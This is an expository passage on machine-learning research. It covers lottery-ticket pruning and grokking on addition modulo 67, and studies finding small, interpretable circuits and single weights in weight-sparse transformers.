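In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) looked for lottery tickets. Their main task was addition modulo 67, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. They trained a small network until it generalized, removed the smallest 60% of its weights and returned the rest to their initial values. When they trained this subnetwork, accuracy on new sums rose almost together with accuracy on the training sums, without most of the usual delay between the two.

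Reducing a full network's initial weights to the same overall size didn't remove the delay, and neither did pruning the same share of weights at random or with methods that choose which weights to prune before training. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of the successful tickets' connections removed it. The weights of these tickets also developed a repeating pattern that suits modular addition much earlier than the full network's weights did.

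How well the subnetworks generalized depended on when the researchers took the mask. Masks from before epoch 25,000 gave subnetworks that didn't fully generalize, and the test accuracy they later reached corresponded to the full network's accuracy when the mask was taken. All the subnetworks started from the same initial weights, so the difference came from what the full network had learned by the time of each mask. This agrees with the argument that tickets relearn a solution the full network has already found.

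Keeping a network sparse throughout training may produce more readable circuits than pruning an ordinary one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights held at zero. On a set of simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The circuits could perform the tasks without the rest of the model, and removing only them severely reduced the model's performance.

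*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In weight-sparse transformers, a substantial share of the nonzero weights had an explanation that passed the paper's tests, a far larger share than in ordinary models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so a weight that looks unnecessary for one task may still be needed for another.
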